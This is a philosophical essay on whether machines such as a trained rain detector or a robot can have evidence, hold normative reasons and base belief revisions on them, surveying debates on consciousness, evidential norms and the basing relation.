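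Even views that allow models to have reasons give little support to the idea that non-normative evidence can fully ground a reason. Brandom treats entitlement to a claim as a normative status, and he denies that we can fully describe the practice of giving reasons in non-normative terms. A robot must be part of such a practice for a camera signal to help entitle it to say that the corridor is blocked. If models do have reasons on this view, it is because they have entered the practice, not because of their data and sensors alone.

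### Does evidence require consciousness?

So far it hasn't mattered whether the robot is conscious of the chair. Smithies argues in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* that it does matter, because perception justifies beliefs about the world only if it is *phenomenally conscious*, meaning there is something it is like to have it.

Smithies's main evidence comes from people with *blindsight*. Damage to the visual cortex leaves them, by their own report, unable to see anything in part of their visual field. If an experimenter shows them an X or an O there and makes them guess which it is, they often get it right. Until they learn that their guesses are reliable, they don't form beliefs about what is there. Smithies considers this perfectly rational, because their problem is with vision and not with reasoning. But if the unconscious information in their brains justified a belief, they would be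 ignoring good evidence by suspending judgement. He concludes that this information doesn't justify a belief.

Smithies considers whether the patients lack only the tendency to form beliefs by imagining *super-blindsight*, in which someone spontaneously forms beliefs about the blind area, still without any visual experience. He thinks these beliefs are no better justified, since a disposition to believe something doesn't make it rational. His deeper explanation is that a conscious experience of an X justifies believing both that an X is there and that one is having this experience, and therefore that one has justification for the first belief. Unconscious information doesn't justify beliefs about itself. If it could justify beliefs about the world, someone could be justified in believing "There is an X there, and I have no justification to believe it", which seems absurd.

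Michael Huemer's view is related but broader. He holds that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it unless she has grounds for doubt. A seeming is an experience with a distinctive feel of truth, and it can be intellectual as well as perceptual. Smithies denies that a merely intellectual feeling of confidence can provide this justification, because the confidence itself may be unjustified. Huemer's principle makes seemings *sufficient* for some justification but leaves open whether there are other sources, so it neither supports nor rules out justification from a non-conscious detector. Smithies does rule it out, because he holds that consciousness is *necessary*.

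Smithies goes further in a companion post, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, where he argues that an unconscious creature has no beliefs and so can't revise any. Speakers of a language unconsciously represent rules of grammar, but someone who denies such a rule when a linguist states it isn't being irrational. Her belief ought to fit with her other beliefs, but it needn't fit with what her language system represents. Smithies thinks that beliefs are subject to rational norms because they dispose us to make conscious judgements, which the representations of grammar don't. On his view, if the detector has no consciousness, its 0.659 is at best like one of those representations, and the move from 0.30 to 0.659 isn't belief revision.

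Smithies's view doesn't rule out non-normative grounds. He says that some non-normative difference must explain the normative difference between beliefs and representations of grammar, and he proposes a disposition to produce conscious judgements. So in his view, the most basic thing the detector lacks is a non-normative feature. A firing sensor would still be evidence of rain, in that it makes rain more probable, but it would be evidence for the engineer, who can see the flag, rather than for the detector.

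### The case for unconscious evidence

In *Unconscious Perceptual Justification* (2018), Berger, Nanay and Quilty-Dunn start from a patient known as P.S., who had no conscious vision of the left side of things after brain damage. Researchers showed her pairs of pictures in which one house had flames coming from its left side. She said the houses were the same and that it was silly to ask which she would rather live in, but when she had to choose, she picked the house that wasn't burning about 75–80% of the time. Berger and his co-authors think her unconscious perception of the flames made this choice reasonable, whereas a bump on the head that caused the same choice wouldn't have.

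Berger (2020), in *Perceptual Consciousness Plays No Epistemic Role*, adds the case of TN, a man with blindsight who walked down a corridor full of obstacles while claiming to see nothing. His movements were slow and deliberate, so Berger thinks he had unconscious beliefs about where the obstacles were. If we explain a sighted person's route by her beliefs and what she saw, it seems arbitrary to explain TN's differently. However, reliable avoidance may show only that information guided his movements. The robot could avoid a chair in the same way, and whether it would then have a belief is the question in dispute. Phillips doubts that the perception in these cases is unconscious, arguing that we should assume by default that all perception is conscious, and that P.S. may simply have been reluctant to report the flames.

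Berger offers two answers to the argument from blindsight. He might accept that patients who suspend judgement are not to blame but are less than ideally rational, as all of us are when we can't use everything our minds have registered. Or he might say that the norms of rationality apply only between states of the same kind, so that conscious beliefs should fit conscious evidence and unconscious beliefs should fit unconscious evidence. TN's conscious doubt and his unconscious belief in the obstacles could then both be justified, even if he wouldn't be justified in combining them into an absurd whole.

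In *Book Symposium*, Miyazono questions whether Smithies's argument concerns the same patients throughout. The claims that the patients suspend judgement and are rational rest on observations of real people, but Smithies stipulates that the patients have no beliefs about their own reliability. Real patients may suspend judgement because they believe they can't see in that area, and this belief could cancel a justification that their unconscious vision would otherwise provide. Patients who lack this belief might not suspend judgement.

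This objection matters for machines because a simple machine can satisfy the stipulation. The detector has no beliefs about its reliability and doesn't suspend judgement when its sensor fires, so the observation that rational patients do suspend judgement doesn't directly apply to it. Smithies would have to rely on his judgement about super-blindsight, which Berger and others don't share, or on the argument from absurd combinations of beliefs. The detector can't form the belief "I have no justification", so it can't hold such a combination, but Smithies could answer that the combination would be unacceptable even for a thinker who never held it.

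Berger, Nanay and Quilty-Dunn also ask why a state would have to be conscious to justify a belief. If consciousness has no causal role, its power to justify seems to be a brute fact, and nothing explains why unconscious states couldn't justify beliefs too. If it does have a causal role, they find nothing in the leading theories that would make that role necessary for justification. On the global workspace theory, for example, a state is conscious when it is available to many systems in the mind. Wide availability gives a state more influence, but a narcissist's high opinion of herself is also very influential without being justified. On higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the person is aware of being in it. Berger and colleagues see no reason why adding the thought "I see red" would make seeing red stronger evidence.

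Their argument removes an obstacle to justified belief in non-conscious systems, but it doesn't show that such systems have justified beliefs. P.S. and TN are conscious people with ordinary beliefs and goals, and the unconscious perceptions belong to them. Berger counts such states as perception partly because they represent things from the person's own position, involve perceptual constancies and interact with what the person wants. The detector does none of this, but a robot that keeps track of a chair as it moves, and changes its route because it is trying to reach the lift, comes much closer.

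Smithies's requirement could also exclude fewer systems than it seems to, since he takes no side on whether consciousness is functional. If the global workspace theory is correct, and the robot's image of the chair is available to its planning, memory and speech in the right way, the robot is conscious of the chair and may have evidence by his standard. If consciousness is something more than any such function, the robot could do everything a sighted person does in the corridor and still have no reason to believe a chair is there.

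## Does evidence give a reason to believe without a norm?

Suppose Smithies is wrong about consciousness, and the rain detector can have evidence. Its sensor fires, which raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.659. That might be enough to give the detector a reason to expect rain, or the firing might be a reason only because there is a norm that thinkers should follow their evidence. The answer depends partly on what kind of fact it is that the firing is evidence of rain.

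### Is being evidence already normative?

Spots on the skin indicate measles, and a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. On the *indicator account*, being evidence is just indicating something in this way. John Skorupski calls such facts "indicative evidence" and distinguishes them from reasons to believe, which he considers normative. Frank Hofmann, who defends a close link between evidence and reasons in *In Defense of Evidential Minimalism* (2023), also thinks evidential facts are non-normative. He takes them to be causal facts, facts about what is true in nearby possibilities, facts about objective probability, or some combination.

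These versions of the account give different results for the detector. Rain causes the sensor to fire, and rain is more frequent in hours when the sensor fires. But a *safe* indicator of rain must occur only with rain in every situation close to the actual one, and the firing is not safe because dew could easily have set the sensor off.

If "probability" means a frequency or a physical chance, none of these facts is about what anyone ought to believe. Some Bayesians instead use "probability" to mean the confidence a rational thinker would have. In that sense, the claim that the firing makes rain more probable is partly about how confident one ought to be, so the evidential fact is normative.

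Frequencies have a difficulty of their own, because the same log can give different frequencies of rain for a single firing. Suppose 100 of the 410 firings came at dawn, when dew is common, and it was raining in only 20 of those hours and in 250 of the other 310. When the sensor next fires at dawn, two frequencies apply, 20% among dawn firings and 65.9% among all firings. Both are non-normative facts about the log, but they can't both be the right level of confidence. A defender of the indicator account can say that a norm of belief settles which figure to use, such as the norm that one should take all one's relevant information into account. The detector has no clock, so it can't tell that a firing came at dawn, and under this norm its confidence should still be 65.9%.

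On the rival view, being evidence for a claim is the same as being a reason to believe it, so nobody has to explain how evidence comes to be a reason. But it seems that something can be evidence without being a reason. Koplik spots, which appear in the mouth, were evidence of measles before any doctor knew of the connection. Buckley notes in *Against Evidential Minimalism* that a doctor who doesn't know of the connection can look straight at the spots and possess the evidence only in a very weak sense. Defenders of the rival view can answer that there was a reason to diagnose measles, although nobody yet had it.

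A harder case is the claim that it is raining on a certain uninhabited island and nobody believes that it is. Dark clouds in a satellite image nobody has looked at could be evidence for this claim, but anyone who came to believe it would make it false, so it is odd to say that the clouds are a reason to believe it. Hofmann mentions such claims and sets them aside, but they are also awkward for him, since he thinks strong evidence always provides a reason under fairly undemanding conditions.

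A contributor to a Syndicate symposium argues that evidence supports the truth of a claim, while a reason to believe supports a thinker's state of believing it. If so, the two relations are distinct, and someone who accepts the indicator account has to explain how they are connected.

### Hofmann's argument

Hofmann's explanation starts from an idea of John Broome's, that normative reasons are facts that explain why someone ought to do something. Hofmann applies it to the correctness of beliefs. By "correct" he means that the believer has made no mistake, which is more than the belief's merely being true. Applied to the detector, and assuming that it has beliefs, his argument runs as follows:

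1. A normative reason for a belief is a fact that fully or partly grounds the belief's correctness.
2. A belief is correct if and only if the believer holds it on the basis of sufficient evidence.
3. The sensor has fired, and this is sufficient evidence of rain.
4. The detector believes that it is raining on the basis of the firing.
5. So the firing partly grounds the correctness of the detector's belief.
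6. So the firing is a normative reason for that belief.

The firing is not a normative fact, and neither is the fact that it is evidence of rain. So on this argument, a non-normative fact can *be* a normative reason, just as an ordinary piece of metal can be legal tender.

Philosophers have proposed alternatives to Premise 1. T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit held that nothing more basic explains what makes a fact a reason. Hofmann objects that this leaves something unexplained that his own view explains. Others say that a reason is a good starting point for reasoning. Hofmann thinks this view has trouble with undercutting defeaters, which weaken the link between evidence and hypothesis. If the engineer learns that a neighbour's hose wet the contacts, the firing stops being a reason to expect rain, yet "the sensor fired, so it is probably raining" is still a good pattern of reasoning in general.

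Premise 3 is doubtful for our detector. Hofmann suggests that sufficient evidence is a safe indicator, and the firing isn't one. He also allows other definitions, such as a probability threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, one firing would not be sufficient. Two independent firings would give 0.897, and three would give 0.975. Hofmann states his norm for outright belief, so for a forecast of 0.659 we need a graded version of premise 2, on which a degree of confidence is correct if and only if the thinker bases it on evidence that supports that degree. The same steps lead from this graded norm to the conclusion that the firing is a reason for a confidence of 0.659.

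He gives a parallel argument for people who have evidence but haven't yet formed a belief. If someone has sufficient evidence for a claim, has the question in mind and can follow the evidence, she ought to form the belief. The evidence partly grounds this "ought", so it is again a reason.

### What the norm adds

In both arguments the evidence is only a partial ground. Four things together make the belief correct: the firing, the fact that the firing is evidence of rain, the detector's basing its belief on the firing, and the norm in premise 2. Hofmann thinks that the norm holds in every possible world, so the other three could never be met without it. But this doesn't make those three a full ground, because the norm may still be part of what makes the belief correct.

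Premise 1 also implies, surprisingly, that the norm itself is a reason to believe that it is raining, since it counts every partial ground of correctness as a reason. Clayton Littlejohn defends something similar for cases where evidence is lacking. Someone with no evidence about whether a tree has an even number of leaves ought not to believe that it does, but no piece of evidence gives her a reason not to. Littlejohn concludes that her reason comes from the norm against believing without sufficient evidence.

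In *Norm-reasons and evidentialism*, Hofmann and Piller (2018) offer two replies. A defender of evidence can accept that the norm is a reason of a higher-level kind, and add that it plays the same part when the evidence is sufficient. Or she can deny that the norm contributes anything, because it only describes the force that evidence already has. Hofmann and Piller compare the second reply with the view that only people's welfare matters in deciding what to do. Someone who holds that view will accept the rule "maximise welfare", but the rule isn't a reason in addition to people's welfare. On the second reply, the person under the tree should suspend judgement because her evidence as a whole favours neither answer.

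Whether evidence could be a full ground depends on which of these replies is right. Suppose someone has three coins in one pocket and two in the other, so she has an odd number of coins. Three plus two is necessarily odd, but we can disagree about whether this arithmetical truth helps to make her number of coins odd or only describes how the coins make it odd. If the norm of belief likewise only describes how a belief is made correct, then the evidence and the fact that the belief is based on it could fully ground the belief's correctness.

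An argument in the spirit of Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise seems to support the second reading, but it doesn't show that evidence alone can make a belief correct. If evidence can't do so without a norm connecting evidence with correctness, it is unclear why the evidence and that norm together could do so without a further norm connecting *them* with correctness. This regress shows that some facts must ground correctness without a further norm, but those facts could be the evidence and the first norm together.

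### Could training supply the norm?

Hofmann thinks that the norm of belief probably has non-normative grounds. He suggests that the norm holds because the function of our belief-forming capacities is to produce true beliefs in response to sufficient evidence, but he leaves the details for another occasion. If he is right, a reason to believe would depend on a norm, but its ultimate grounds would all be non-normative.

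Training looks like a good source for such a function, because the explanation of why the detector has the number 0.659 includes how well that number fits the evidence, not just whether the forecasts came true.

But training can also select for the wrong response to evidence. If the detector were trained with absolute error as its loss, it would forecast rain with certainty after every firing. If a state's function sets its norm, this device *ought* to be certain of rain when its evidence supports a confidence of 0.659. One could reply that such a device doesn't believe or reason. Hofmann, in *The norm of reasoning*, holds that reasoning is by its nature subject to a norm of following sufficient normative reasons, so a device that isn't subject to this norm doesn't reason. On this view, whether a machine reasons would depend partly on the loss its engineer chose.

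Even with the right loss, a function might not supply a norm with any authority, as the tapeworm's hooks suggest. Mona Simion, who also derives norms of belief from function, discusses this worry using the example of the mafia. Mafia practices may survive because they kill efficiently, which would give the mafia norms of efficient killing, but those norms have no authority over the rest of us. She answers that forming beliefs well is generally good for our survival, which gives epistemic norms a force that mafia norms lack. This answer doesn't apply to the detector, which has no interest in surviving. Accurate forecasts benefit the engineer, so any authority the norm has over the detector's 0.659 seems to come from her purposes.

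### Pointless beliefs

Hofmann's second norm, for people who haven't yet formed a belief, faces an objection that Gilbert Harman raised against similar norms. Anything we know implies endless trivial claims. For example, if the sensor has fired, then either the sensor has fired or the moon is made of cheese. A norm to believe everything our evidence supports would require us to clutter our minds with such claims.

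Buckley develops this into an argument against *evidential minimalism*, the view that strong evidence provides a reason to believe by itself or under undemanding conditions, such as possessing the evidence and having the question in mind. In his main example, Katlyn is 32, good at arithmetic and bored at home. She could easily work out that she has been alive for more than 200,000 hours, since 32 years come to about 280,000. When a friend asks her how many hours she has lived, she brushes off the question. Buckley thinks nobody could fairly criticise her for not forming the belief. He argues that if her evidence were a normative reason, ignoring it would leave her open to some kind of criticism, so he concludes that it is not one.

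Hofmann replies that "open to criticism" is ambiguous. In a strong sense, people are open to criticism only for mistakes that matter. Katlyn isn't open to criticism in this sense, but that may be because the question is pointless, not because she lacked a reason. In a weak sense, people are open to criticism whenever they make an epistemic mistake, however trivial. Hofmann thinks Katlyn may well have made one, though he admits this notion is rather technical and rarely comes up in ordinary life.

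In his reply, also called *Against Evidential Minimalism* (2024), Buckley objects that calling this a mistake takes for granted the standard he disputes. He adds that people can fall short of any standard, including an arbitrary one, so even if Katlyn did make a mistake in the weak sense, it wouldn't follow that she had a reason to do otherwise. Her case is also common, since we constantly have strong evidence about things that don't matter. *Degrees of Epistemic Criticizability* treats openness to criticism as a matter of degree, which might allow Hofmann to say that Katlyn's failing is real but very slight.

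Schmidt (2021), in *Epistemic Blame and the Normativity of Evidence*, accepts that reasons for belief must be reflected in how we hold each other responsible. He argues that they are, because we stop trusting people on a subject when they violate norms of evidence, and he counts this as a purely epistemic kind of blame. The engineer would also stop relying on a detector that ignored its sensor, but she would do the same with a broken thermometer, so her loss of trust doesn't show that the detector violated a norm with any authority over it.

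Katlyn's case is better evidence against a *duty* to believe than against a *reason* to believe. A consideration can count in favour of a belief without requiring it. Buckley is inclined to think that evidence can provide *warranting* reasons, which make a belief appropriate but not obligatory. He argues that this doesn't help minimalists, because Katlyn gets such a reason only by doing the sum, which is not an undemanding condition. That seems right for the sum, but Buckley also describes Katlyn noticing that "Either my name is Katlyn or aliens exist" follows from something she knows. She has no calculation left to do, and if she believed the claim, her belief would be well supported. Here strong evidence seems to warrant a belief even if she has no further interest in the matter.

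Buckley also allows that there may be a norm telling people who *already* have a view to fit it to their evidence. This is close to premise 2 of Hofmann's first argument, so Buckley's objection leaves that premise mostly intact. It is also the norm that matters for the detector, which issues a forecast every hour and cannot skip one. The only question is whether 0.659 is a better forecast than some other number after the sensor fires.

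### A reason to have a view at all

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen thinks cases like Katlyn's show that something is missing. His *How to be a teleologist about epistemic reasons* discusses the teleological conception of reasons, on which a person has a reason to believe something only if believing it is valuable or leads to something valuable. As Schmidt reports, he proposes that when there is evidence for a claim, someone ought to believe it if she has reason, all things considered, to form any belief about the matter. The engineer has such a reason, because rain would damage her floor. If she sold the building and left the detector running, its firing would still be evidence of rain, but perhaps no one would be left who ought to believe that it is raining.

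Hofmann replies that the need for this extra reason is only an assumption. Evidence doesn't fully ground a reason to believe, but he thinks the norm of belief supplies what is missing, and that norm doesn't depend on anyone's interests. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't explain why trivial evidence seems to require nothing of us. Schmidt describes the difficulty as a dilemma. If the norm has no condition about what matters, it is hard to see why violating it is significant, but if it has one, it no longer seems purely epistemic.

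Kiesewetter, in *Epistemic Normativity Without Epistemic Teleology*, presents the problem as three plausible claims that can't all be true: epistemic reasons are normative, reasons are normative only if it is good to conform to them, and conforming to epistemic reasons need not be good. Steglich-Petersen's approach amounts to giving up the first claim where nothing of value is at stake. Kiesewetter defends the second and argues that anyone who wants to keep the first has to reject the third. Rejecting the third implies that even a forecast for an empty building is good in some way if it fits the evidence.

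### A duty to believe

Unlike Buckley, Simion holds that people have an epistemic *obligation* to believe whatever sufficient and undefeated evidence supports for them. She uses this to explain what is wrong with people who resist easily available evidence. In her view, a heart in a vat of orange juice would still be working properly if it pumped at the normal rate, but lungs that fail to take in oxygen from the air around them are malfunctioning. She thinks our capacities for belief are like lungs because their function is to generate knowledge, which they can't do without taking in evidence.

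Simion also argues for the obligation from conflicts of evidence. Suppose Mary says a train comes at 8 a.m., and someone equally reliable says it comes at 7 a.m. The second report partly defeats the first, and we aren't allowed to ignore it, so defeating evidence creates an obligation. But Mary's report also carries weight against the second one. Simion claims that a mere permission can't carry weight against an obligation, and concludes that supporting evidence creates obligations too.

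That claim seems false in other areas. If someone has promised to help a friend move house, a bad back may permit her to stay at home. It outweighs the promise without obliging her to stay, since she could still go and help. Evidence might similarly make a belief permissible despite objections without making it compulsory. If Katlyn is to escape the obligation, Simion also has to limit it. She accepts that nobody could be expected to form beliefs about everything in their visual field, so the scope of the obligation depends heavily on what counts as easily available evidence *for* someone.

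On Simion's view, a detector that stayed at 0.30 when its sensor fired would be malfunctioning, at least if training can give it the right function. It wouldn't be malfunctioning if it ignored wet pavement in view of a camera it isn't connected to, because that evidence isn't available to it. But this is only a claim about how the detector is supposed to work. Whether the detector therefore has a *reason* to move to 0.659 still depends on where norms get their authority.

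### Where could the norm come from?

In "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969), W. V. Quine proposed that philosophers stop trying to justify science from a foundation in experience and instead study, as part of psychology, how people get from the slight stimulation of their senses to a rich theory of the world. For the detector's 0.659, this study is already complete. Jaegwon Kim objected in 1988 that Quine had changed the subject. Epistemologists want to know whether evidence *supports* a theory, and Kim considered this a normative question that an account of causes doesn't address. Quine later said that normative epistemology survives as a branch of engineering, the technology of seeking truth. By that standard the detector's forecasts do well, but only for someone who wants accuracy. In Kim's view, this leaves open whether the forecasts are justified. But Kim also held that beliefs that are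 alike in every non-normative respect must be equally justified, which fits well with the idea that non-normative facts ultimately ground justification.

*Instrumentalists* try to derive the missing authority from people's goals. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper explain in *Instrumental reasons for belief* that the view treats epistemic normativity as a special kind of instrumental normativity, so that people have reason to believe what serves a goal such as having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. Hilary Kornblith argues that nearly everyone has this goal, because people need true beliefs to get almost anything else they want. The detector has no goals, so on this view it has no reason of its own to give 0.659, though the engineer has good reason to rely on that figure.

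Thomas Kelly objects that evidence gives people reasons whether or not they want the truth. In an example that Buckley adapts from him, Liz doesn't want to know how a film ends, but a friend tells her before she can object. She now has as much reason to believe her friend's account of the ending as if she had asked for it. An instrumentalist can reply that knowing the ending might still be useful, but that reply is weak when Liz's only relevant goal is to remain ignorant. The example supports the view that evidence can favour a belief that serves none of the believer's goals.

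A *reductionist* thinks that facts about epistemic reasons just are facts about evidence and probability. Chris Heathwood defends this position by contrasting belief with ethics. G. E. Moore argued that however we describe an action in non-moral terms, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Heathwood thinks there is no such open question about belief. Once we know that someone's evidence makes rain likely, we can't sensibly wonder whether she has any epistemic reason to expect rain. On this view, the counts and the firing give a confidence of 0.659 all the epistemic support it could have.

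The question seems closed, though, only if "makes likely" means that the evidence supports rain *on balance*. If the phrase means that rain has a certain frequency, the question is open. Someone who knows that rain accompanied 65.9% of all firings and 20% of dawn firings can sensibly ask how confident she has reason to be when the sensor fires at dawn. A reductionist would have to say, without relying on a norm, which frequency counts.

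Terence Cuneo, by contrast, holds that epistemic reasons are as authoritative as moral ones and apply to us regardless of what we want. In *The Normative Web* (2007) he argues that anyone who rejects moral facts because they would be too strange must also reject epistemic facts, which would be strange in the same ways. If these facts are also irreducible, the counts and the firing can't by themselves provide a reason in favour of 0.659. There would also have to be a basic fact that evidence of this kind is a reason for belief, and we couldn't discover that fact by examining the log, the loss or the wiring.

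Sharon Street thinks that if facts about reasons were independent of our attitudes, our beliefs about them would be true only by luck. Evers (2015), in *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons*, summarises her argument as a dilemma about the nature of belief. On one account, believing something partly consists in taking certain considerations as reasons for it, and Street argues that this account is inconsistent with attitude-independent reasons. If we reject the account, we have to explain why people's views about reasons match the independent truth. Street finds it incredible that they match by chance, and unscientific to suppose that we have a special faculty for detecting normative truths. She thinks the good explanation is that creatures who treated a claim's likelihood as a reason to believe it tended to have true beliefs and so survived, but that realists, who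 believe in the independent facts, can't use this explanation.

Hofmann answers that they can, because the evolutionary story is compatible with such facts. But that compatibility doesn't explain the match. Hofmann's idea that function grounds the norm would explain it better. If people treat evidence as a reason because doing so led their ancestors to true beliefs, and the norm of belief holds because of that same history, then the match is no coincidence. Evers also thinks realists can keep their view on either side of the dilemma.

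On Street's own view, *constructivism*, a thinker's reasons depend on what follows from her evaluative attitudes, which include treating one thing as a reason for another. The engineer treats firings as a reason to expect rain, so they are a reason for her. The detector responds to firings, but it has a reason for its 0.659 only if responding in this way is already a kind of evaluation. Street has sometimes said that even an unreflective tendency to experience one thing as favouring another is an evaluative attitude, but it is doubtful that the detector experiences anything.

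An *error theorist* denies that there are any irreducibly normative reasons. In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), Jonas Olson accepts that his case against such reasons in ethics also counts against them in epistemology. Critics object that there would then be no reason to believe his theory. Olson replies that an argument can still show that the theory is true. Similarly, the detector's firing can still indicate rain, and 0.659 can still meet the standard of matching the log. On this view, there is no further fact that the detector or anyone else ought to meet that standard.

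Kiesewetter, in *Are epistemic reasons normative?*, distinguishes nihilism, the view that there are no epistemic reasons, from the milder view that they exist but aren't normative. He considers nihilism close to absurd, since it implies that there are no epistemic reasons to believe in climate change. The milder view avoids this, but its defenders have to say what kind of reasons epistemic reasons are. They aren't operative reasons, the reasons for which someone holds a belief, because there can be strong evidence for something nobody believes. They also don't simply explain why a claim is true, since a weather forecast is a reason to expect rain but doesn't explain the rain. Some anti-normativists compare epistemic reasons to reasons within a game, such as a reason to move a chess piece. The firing would then favour 0.659 within the practice of forecasting, and someone with no reason to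 take part in that practice could ignore it.

### An AI without the concept of a reason

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, and Sammy Martin, who defends it, discussed a related problem online. Gloor had written a dialogue in which an AI tells a man that it has no concept of an irreducibly normative fact. Martin objected that the AI's position proves little, because it results from how someone built the AI and not from evidence that there are no such facts. Gloor agreed that he should have given the AI an argument.

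Martin then tried to write an argument about epistemic facts for the AI. If Bob mentions something obvious, such as our always having a reason to believe that 2 + 2 = 4, the AI can say that people are simply disposed to agree about this. If he mentions something controversial, such as whether we have reason to believe in alien life, the AI can ask what it would even mean for one side to be right. To complete the argument, the AI has to claim that very few epistemic statements seem obvious to everyone, and Martin thinks the argument fails there. He can't imagine expert reasoners disagreeing about everything to do with evidence, because reality would have to be unknowable. He concludes from the extremely strong agreement among reasoners that epistemic facts don't depend on what anyone thinks. Gloor was less sure how much agreement to expect, and held that normative concepts have meaning only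 if we connect them to what human experts would converge on.

Agreement on what to believe doesn't require agreement about reasons. If the engineer trained a hundred rain detectors on the same log with the same loss, all of them would forecast 0.659 after a firing, and none would have the concept of a reason. The log and the training explain their agreement. Martin says that the normative reality behind epistemic facts is just objective reality, which sounds more like Heathwood's reduction than Cuneo's irreducible facts. Convergence among experts also depends on who counts as an expert. Yudkowsky's counter-inductive minds would never agree with us about the next sunrise, and excluding them as bad reasoners assumes the standard of good reasoning that the convergence was supposed to establish.

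Martin is right, however, that an AI's lack of a concept isn't evidence against the facts the concept is about. People had reasons long before anyone had a theory of reasons. If there is a norm of belief, it could apply to Gloor's AI just as the castling rule applies to the chess beginner.

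## What must a system represent to revise a belief for a reason?

A norm of belief might apply to Gloor's AI even though the AI has no concept of a reason, but it's less clear whether the AI could ever revise a belief *for* a reason. Suppose the engineer sees the sensor fire and knows that firings are correlated with rain, but expects rain only because her horoscope predicted it. She has a good reason to expect rain, but she doesn't base her belief on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally think that a belief is justified only if the believer bases it on a reason. The firing seems to be the only plausible basis for the detector's forecast of 0.659, but we haven't yet shown that the detector bases its forecast on anything.

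### When does a cause become a basis?

Philosophers usually analyse basing as a kind of causation, in which the reason has to produce or sustain the belief. But a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered and spills hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't evidence that his leg hurts. Philosophers call this the problem of *deviant causal chains*. A deviant chain can have a single link. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies quotes John Turri's case of Wilt, whose belief that the lettuce has wilted directly causes, through a neural malfunction, his belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. A voltage spike that pushes the detector to 0.659 on a dry day looks like the same sort of fault.

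Kevin McCain tries to solve the problem by counting only direct causes as bases. The pain directly causes the man's belief that his leg hurts, and seeing Sylvia doesn't, so McCain's theory handles Plantinga's case. It seems to fail in Wilt's case, where nothing comes between the two beliefs. It is also awkward for deep networks, in which a camera state may affect the output only through dozens of intermediate states. If each of these counts as a separate cause, a robot's belief that the corridor is blocked would be based only on the last one.

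Turri proposes that the causing must manifest one of the person's *cognitive traits*, such as a habit of taking experience at face value. The detector fits this fairly well, because training gave it a stable disposition to move to 0.659 when the sensor fires. The move manifests that disposition when dew sets off the sensor, but not when a spike bypasses it. However, Turri means dispositions to form or keep beliefs and similar attitudes, so the detector qualifies only if its 0.659 is such an attitude.

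*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes the *dispositional* account, on which someone bases a belief on a reason if she is disposed to revise or give up the belief when she loses the reason. The man with the scalded leg would go on believing that it hurt even if he learned that the woman wasn't Sylvia, so this account gets his case right. The detector passes this test, since its number falls from 0.659 to 30/590, or about 0.05, when the sensor goes silent. But if a voltage spike raised the number, the number would also fall when the spike ended, so the test can't distinguish a reason from a fault in a device without memory.

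On the *doxastic* account, whether a person bases a belief on a reason depends on whether the reason seems to them to be a good one. Keith Lehrer supports this kind of view with the case of a superstitious lawyer who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that does show the client's innocence, and he recognises its force. But the crime is so horrible that without the cards he couldn't believe the argument's conclusion. Lehrer thinks the argument still gives him knowledge, though it doesn't cause his belief. Alvin Goldman finds this unconvincing, because the cards alone settled what the lawyer believes. Goldman's doubt seems especially apt for language models. A model could produce a sensible list of reasons for an answer that had different causes, and it would be strange if the list could make those reasons the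 basis of the answer.

Ru Ye combines the two ideas in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. A reason has to cause the belief, and has to do so *because* the person believes it supports the belief. The man with the scalded leg doesn't think seeing Sylvia supports anything about his leg, so seeing her is not his basis. The detector has no beliefs about support, so it doesn't base its forecast on the firing either. Ye thinks that if a creature lacks even a simple awareness of support, we can't distinguish its case from a deviant causal chain.

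Firings lead the detector to 0.659 because they went with rain in the log, whereas the effect of a voltage spike has no such explanation. The fact that firings support rain helps explain why the detector responds to them, although nothing in the detector represents that fact. This can't fully explain basing, because people also base beliefs on bad reasons. The horoscope doesn't support rain, so no fact about support explains its influence on the engineer. Ye can point out that she *believes* it supports rain. A theory that doesn't require such beliefs has to explain bad reasons in some other way, perhaps by a disposition that works well elsewhere.

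Ye's requirement also seems too strong for some human cases. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes a hypothetical bar that exposes its customers to subliminal messages saying it sells hot pretzels. Many come to believe this without being aware of any message. If they respond reliably to such messages, we might credit them with knowledge based on a reason they couldn't name.

### Taking the evidence to support the conclusion

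Many philosophers think that inference, at least, requires the thinker to have a view about whether the premises support the conclusion. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Under his *taking condition*, she infers this only if she takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that.

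Boghossian motivates his condition on inference with a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, and its content matters, but he doesn't infer one from the other. According to Boghossian (2018), *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, inference differs in that it establishes one belief as the thinker's basis for another, so that we can assess the basis as good or bad and hold her responsible for how well she reasoned. Machines fail this test because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning. At most, we hold their designers, builders or users responsible.

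Smithies thinks the condition demands too much. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog hears it and fetches a ball to play with. Both seem to know who is at the door, and it is hard to see how they could know except by inference. But the toddler has only a few words and presumably no concept of support. Adults also reason without considering support. Someone might go to bed wondering whether the forecast will lead a friend to cancel a bike ride, and wake up knowing that it will.

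Boghossian replies that taking can be tacit, like the rules for using a phone that still guide our fingers after we stop thinking about them. He also guesses that children acquire a general notion of support at about three or four, when they learn the difference between appearance and reality. That could account for the sleeping adult, but the toddler is too young to have the notion and the dog never acquires it. Smithies adds that adults may sometimes believe one claim supports another only because they already find themselves ready to infer the second from the first.

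Boghossian allows one exception to the taking requirement, for perceptual beliefs that simply accept what an experience presents. On his view, a robot that could reason at all would need no taking state to get from seeing a chair to believing that a chair is there, but it would need one to infer from this that the corridor is blocked. Smithies asks why the requirements should differ, since both beliefs rest on reasons. A child can also be sad because she has lost a toy without representing the loss as a reason for sadness. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, also thinks we should expect a single account of believing and acting for reasons.

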